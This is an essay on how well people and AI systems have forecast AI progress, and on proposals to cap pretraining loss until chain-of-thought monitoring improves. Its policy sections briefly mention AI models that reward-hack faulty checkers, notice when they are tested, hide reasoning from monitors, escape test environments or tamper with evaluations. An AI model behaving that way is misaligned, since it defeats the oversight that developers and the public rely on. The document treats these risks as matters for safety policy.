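Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were much better. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, collected them from 421 people, starting in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most experts.

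| Benchmark | What it tests | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine learning research, with 1 as a human baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

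On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. It was too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on FrontierMath.

Some of these results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's organisers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a version of the test that was no longer in use by the end of the year.

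The forecasters' 80% intervals were also about right, with 81% of them containing the result across the five benchmarks. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. Roughly 130 to 150 people gave valid intervals for each benchmark. The OSWorld share may be somewhat too high, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after writing its analysis. People who entered intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

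The same people did worse on questions other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have produced only about $19 billion.

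Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Forecasters were most wrong about biology, where many didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help.

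One entrant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. They noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, which nobody can score fully until the year is over.

### The expert panel since 2025

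The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. This is a much broader group than AI Digest's, and its forecasts have been lower relative to what happened.

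In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

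That miss sounds worse than it is because the test had only 15 problems. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to solving two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On a test this small, luck alone typically shifts the score by about 12 percentage points. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem but had together solved three. Comparing GPT-5.2 with any one of them therefore overstates how much AI had improved.

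The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is a better test. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In 18 days, the record had risen nearly as much as forecasters expected it to in about eight months. Stronger models have come out since, so the medians will almost certainly be too low.

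The experts' forecast matches METR's original seven-month trend closely:

doubling time = 8.4 months / log₂(3.4/1.5) = 7.1 months.

At the faster pace that Greenblatt estimated for 2025, the horizon would instead reach 5.6 hours by the end of 2026.

The experts also expected the trend to slow sharply. They expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the last eight months of 2026, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. Both increases are about 1.2 doublings, so they allowed at least three years for the second and only eight months for the first. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together perfectly, but this is a large gap. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

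LEAP's largest miss so far may be in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply about a 6% chance in the first year. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

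These examples probably exaggerate the panel's bias. A new model can show within weeks that a year-end forecast was too low, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on 2,018 Metaculus questions, only 35 of which had resolved Yes before a scheduled date that was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the share of events that happened, at any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect could be much larger in a short list of AI forecasts that people noticed because a model had just beaten them.

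### Do people usually expect too little?

Outside benchmarks, people have often expected too much. Researchers at Tel Aviv University checked 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve fields. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that, overall, events happened about as often as predicted, even when the researchers checked the forecasts only a quarter of the way into a contract's life. But forecasters overestimated the chance of events involving technology.

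That result covers all technology, so it may not hold for AI. It could also be compatible with the low benchmark forecasts. Many technology questions are about whether a company will do something by a deadline, and companies often run late, as xAI did with Grok 5. But when a question is about the best score by any model, one developer can fail and another can still set the record.

The evidence from Metaculus' AI questions is mixed too. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. It also cites a March 2023 review, which found worse Brier scores on some AI questions than on Metaculus questions in general. The first review came out just before the period in which the predictions of Steinhardt's forecasters were much too low, so a bias measured on old questions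 may be of little use in predicting the bias on new ones.

*2025 in AI predictions* collected published predictions about 2025 made from 2023 onwards and found that they mostly overestimated what AI would be able to do. It attributes this partly to selection, since people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it. Surveys that ask everyone the same question reduce this bias but don't eliminate it, because people still choose whether to take part.

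AI Digest recruited people who expected rapid progress, while the Persuasion Tournament recruited generalists and experts with a wider range of views, so the improvement from 2022 to 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that people have got better at forecasting AI. Within AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy was well within what chance could produce.

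### Why forecasters missed

LEAP provides the clearest case of people not extrapolating a steep trend. Some of AI Digest's forecasters made the same mistake on Cybench, arguing that the benchmark was hard without working out what the recent rate of improvement implied. Others expected AI companies to hide high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny, a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

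This explanation doesn't work for MATH in 2021, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The record was 6.9%, and few people had tried the test. A better method would have been to check how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. That one case would have justified a much wider interval for MATH, though not a forecast of 50%.

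New methods explain more of the MATH result. Minerva had trained on a large amount of mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning step by step. Forecasters can allow for such improvements without knowing which will happen. For his July 2022 forecast, Steinhardt listed several possible sources of progress and estimated how much each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and he calculated that the actual gain was 18.

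His list left out the additional text that larger models usually train on, which is an important source of progress. He also didn't account for the possibility that a new record-holder might lack some advantage of the old one. The GPT-4 model that set the 2023 record had extra training on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, but most of them did.

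Unpublished results matter most for forecasts a few months ahead. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before many participants in the Persuasion Tournament made their final forecasts that October. Most forecasters couldn't see its results, which would have corrected their forecasts. One person who took part in both that tournament and the Hypermind contest later commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score.

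A similar thing happened during AI Digest's survey, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because these errors offset each other. Forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure had another reason to overshoot, because it was higher than Epoch AI's own best measurement of o3, which was 18.7%.

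Another possibility is that people write questions about benchmarks that AI is about to master, which would make forecasters look too cautious even if they were right about most benchmarks. But MATH doesn't fit this explanation, because at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for AI. Forecasters in his contest also overestimated progress on one benchmark, the one with altered images. AI companies weren't competing on that test in the way they now compete on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of benchmarks probably affects the results, since people mostly ask about tests that developers are working hard to pass, and a forecaster should expect faster progress on those tests than on tests in general.

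### People compared with trend lines

People have rarely forecast much better than a simple trend. In the Persuasion Tournament, the typical individual did not beat either assuming no change or extending the current trend across the 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Many questions were about things that change slowly, so the result doesn't show how well either rule would do on AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would usually be a bad forecast.

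For 2025, AI Digest's forecasters can be set beside the trend lines of Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast scores for January 2026 on two of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | AI Digest's median | Trend line, with the best set-up | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |

The human forecasts were nearly the same as those from extrapolating the trend, and progress on Cybench was faster than the trend. A failure to extrapolate can therefore explain only a small part of the forecasters' error on that benchmark.

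Trends have done better against individual experts on at least one question: how soon AI would forecast as well as the best human forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that the statistician Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. In October 2025 the same researchers extended the trend on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably reached that level. If so, the trend was a few months too slow, Cowen was close and Silver was wrong by about a decade.

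### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions about current events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference is far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

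Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot when ranked individually. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots and lost to the professionals by 12 points, so asking more AI systems doesn't automatically improve a forecast.

These contests cover many subjects, and there is very little evidence on how well AI systems forecast AI benchmarks in particular. Success at forecasting elections or company results may not carry over. A language model's training text mostly describes older models, so it might underestimate the next one unless it looks up recent scores. But it can check every published trend in minutes, which many of the people surveyed apparently didn't do.

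Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, as a remaining weakness of AI systems. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and in November 2026 experts still thought the systems were worse than the best superforecasters. Forecasting a new model often involves conditional questions, such as what it will score if the developer uses ten times as much compute.

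## What do these forecasts say about what the next model will be able to do?

A forecast of a model's size, loss or average benchmark score gives a rough idea of how strong the model will be, but little idea of which new things it will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this mismatch in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss falls smoothly enough that a company can pay for a larger model with some confidence that it will be better, but particular abilities can arrive abruptly. In one of their examples, adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Researchers still disagree about how many such jumps come from the way they score the tasks, but either way, a company would have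 had trouble predicting whether its next model could add.

### Which abilities came with which loss

Jakub Pachocki thinks that new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. His essay for OpenAI matches the company's losses with what its models could newly do:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | New ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | making good use of step-by-step reasoning |
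| below 0.8 | advanced cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | unknown |

He admits that nobody could have filled in the right-hand column beforehand. He also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, says more bluntly in a comment quoted by Zvi that "Not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear where. A forecaster can therefore estimate that OpenAI will probably reach 0.69 in the second half of 2027 without knowing which abilities will appear then.

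The table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Pachocki chose which abilities to list after seeing them. Zvi accepts that the mathematical results came with the 0.76 model but doubts that this shows the lower loss caused them, because everything else about the models was improving too.

Even if an ability requires a certain loss, the date when a company reaches that loss is only the earliest date the ability could appear. For example, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, but OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Someone who had known the exact loss threshold for step-by-step reasoning would still have expected reasoning models 18 months too early.

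Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss approaches its floor. Scaling laws give a way to check how large the next leap might be. If c is the irreducible loss, reducing the gap between the loss and c by a given fraction always takes the same multiple of effective compute. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 reduced the gap by some fraction, and another step of the same size would bring the loss to

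next loss = c + (0.76 − c)² / (0.91 − c).

| Irreducible loss | Loss after another step of the same size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 |

If the irreducible loss is between about 0.59 and 0.66, a model in Pachocki's window would be as far beyond the 0.76 model as that model is beyond GPT-4. That would be an enormous change for a 0.07 drop in loss. If the irreducible loss is lower, the change is smaller. Pachocki doesn't explain how he chose the window.

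### Models with the same loss and very different scores

Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December compares losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. IT之家 also lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
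| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points, which is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these models, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's public index gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Anthropic's figure of 149 is just outside that interval, but the difference is much too small to affect the comparison.

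Loss still matters when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o1's training in reasoning, and GPT-4.5, with a loss 0.028 lower, scored 10 points higher. That ratio isn't a reliable way to convert loss into points, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had a loss of roughly 0.82, or 0.08 below o3's. At 10 points for every 0.028, it would have scored about 178 even if post-training hadn't improved since o3, but the record in early November 2026 was 174, and a different model held it. The ratio is probably too high because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and owed some of its lead to better post-training.

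### Why the loss misses reinforcement learning and reasoning

Reinforcement learning can't change the pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss on the base model. Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing training data, in which an automatic checker picks out the attempts that worked. This requires the model to succeed occasionally from the start. Suppose a developer pays for 1,000 attempts at a task:

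| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

This could explain how Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right. Better pretraining might raise the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to reinforce and make the ability reliable. The ability then seems to appear at a particular loss, but that loss also depends on how many attempts the developer runs and whether anyone has built a checker for the task.

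Developers also raise the chance of early success by buying worked examples from human experts. Patel stresses how specific these examples are and suggests reading the job advertisements of Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply them. The companies have recruited people to turn old documents into polished Word files and to write realistic reviews of company mergers. A forecaster might learn more from these advertisements than from a loss curve about which office tasks the next model will do well.

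Longer reasoning also doesn't lower the loss, but for a different reason. Developers measure the loss without letting the model work anything out before it predicts each token. A model that has to answer 37 × 48 immediately must do the whole calculation at once. A model that can first write down that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and 37 × 2 is 74 only has to subtract to get 1,776. The second model may be no better at predicting ordinary text, but it will get far more multiplications right.

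### Why the loss bent when the scores did not

OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching speed-up in benchmark scores, measured by either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. METR now gives a range of four to ten times for the change in the slope of OpenAI's loss, depending on how one fits the trend.

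On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined result. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could hide a break. Each model reasons for ten doublings of its output, or 1,024 times as many tokens as a direct answer:

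| Model | Score without reasoning | Gain per doubling | Score with ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| 2025 | 30 | 3 | 60 |
| 2026 | 50 | 3 | 80 |

The final score rises by 20 points each year. The first year's gain comes entirely from better use of reasoning, with no change in the loss, and the second year's comes entirely from a better base model.

METR publishes notes like this as unfinished work, with less review than its reports. The explanation fits OpenAI's history, since o1 and o3 improved a lot without a lower loss. But it requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, which would be a coincidence. Evaluators could test the explanation by scoring the same models with reasoning turned off, or with a fixed limit on tokens. If it is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026.

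According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

Scores have also sped up while the loss barely moved. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the models' loss was flat. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused this, and that it also explains Anthropic's later acceleration. Someone tracking only the loss of OpenAI's models that year would have missed the change.

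### What size and average scores leave out

Size and training compute are worse guides to ability than loss, because developers differ in how well they use them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of recipes and public training data from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improving the data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and improving the recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two effects multiply, matching a 2025 model with a 2019 recipe and data would take 44 times as much compute. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the factors may differ for large models.

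Patel and Han had trained their models on different data, so they couldn't compare the models by loss on a fixed text. They used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier.

An index such as the ECI comes closer to measuring ability, but a forecast of it still predicts only an average. Suppose the record rises from 174 in November 2026 to 181 in May 2027, as the recent trend implies. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score would rise from 48% to 65%. A forecaster still wouldn't know which unsolved tasks the new model will solve, or what it will be able to do that no benchmark covers.

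### Pachocki's proposal for limits on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he wants AI companies to agree on common limits. They would commit not to go below a certain loss, or past limits on other measurements, until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The companies would then set another limit and another milestone. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

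Such a limit is practical because a developer can forecast the loss before paying for the run. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the developer's forecasts are usually within 1%. A run with a forecast loss of 0.71 should finish between 0.703 and 0.717, so the developer can go ahead. If the forecast is 0.705, the final loss could be as low as 0.698, and the developer would have to make the run smaller or be ready to stop it early. It can't plan this way for a limit on, say, hacking ability, because it can't forecast that ability nearly as well.

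The main alternative so far has been to limit training compute, which is also easy to know in advance. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, isn't sure that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. IT之家 reports a similar criticism from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who thinks that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some capable models and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP.

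In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit all the compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. Their definition deliberately errs towards counting too much, so that companies can't escape the limit by relabelling their work. It ignores activities that use little compute, which keeps the rule simple, but somebody would still have to inspect how each company uses its computers.

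### Objections and other proposals

Kaplan wants shared measures for pacing development but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In his comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3, a minimum allowed loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

He also warns that companies could manipulate the measure once it mattered. For example, a company could switch to tokens 10% longer, which would raise its loss from 0.69 to 0.76, above a limit of 0.70. Measuring bits per byte would prevent this, but a company could still train on less code to keep its loss on a code test high.

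A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this risky because a model trained with a faulty checker can learn to chase the reward instead of doing the task. IT之家 lists misalignment scores from automated tests for four recent Anthropic models: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, and the scores improved with the size of the pretrained model. This somewhat supports the idea that pretraining isn't the most dangerous stage, but Kaplan acknowledges that models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

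According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. The next permitted model might then be a larger jump than it would have been without the wait.

Kaplan would combine several measures instead of using a single limit on loss:

- benchmark indices such as the ECI, measured after post-training;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
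- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors based inside the company;
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

Most of these apply only once a model exists to test. A company could forecast its next model's ECI score, but the trend was 6 points too low for Claude Fable 5.2, which is a large error for a safety limit. It would make more sense to use the forecast loss to decide whether to begin pretraining, and tests of the finished model to decide how to use it. Pachocki's proposal allows this, since it includes "other measurements" besides loss.

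The two also agree that better pretraining can make monitoring harder. Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when told to. These are good reasons to tie pretraining limits to progress in monitoring. Kaplan still thinks monitors can help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers improve the monitors as their models grow.

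METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. Mustafa Suleyman committed Microsoft to publishing its pretraining progress on a common test set and described this as a step towards coordination. In the statement Zvi quotes, he doesn't commit Microsoft to a limit. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate.

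Zvi supports using loss as one measure among several, since it misses "at least half the picture". He thinks every company should publish its loss figures even if nobody can compare them between companies yet, because the first thing to watch is how fast each company's own loss is falling. That seems right for forecasting, but a common limit would eventually need figures that outsiders can compare.

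### How safety frameworks use forecasts

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe abilities, such as helping people make weapons, so developers have to test for them. A forecast can help developers decide when to run those tests.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for improvements after pretraining. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Both companies have since revised these policies. The compute intervals rested on a forecast that a model wouldn't go from clearly safe to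 dangerous within one interval. The three-month rules covered changes that might not show up in compute, like the 15-point difference between GPT-4o and o1.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. In November 2026, after reading METR's report on the company, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. The report estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is a matter of interpretation, but a company that had planned around Greenblatt's range would have been unprepared.

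Anthropic makes its own forecasts. METR's summary of its report, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists projections of future models' metrics among the internal data that METR saw. Outsiders can't check the projections' accuracy unless Anthropic publishes them. Outside forecasters at AI Digest did slightly worse than chance at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025.

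A company can depend less on forecasts if it waits before using a newly trained model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a new rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that nobody outside the company can check.

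The two-week wait gives Anthropic a chance to find abilities that no one predicted, but it is short. OpenAI stepped up its security testing of Astra almost four weeks before launch, and it already knew which ability it was worried about.
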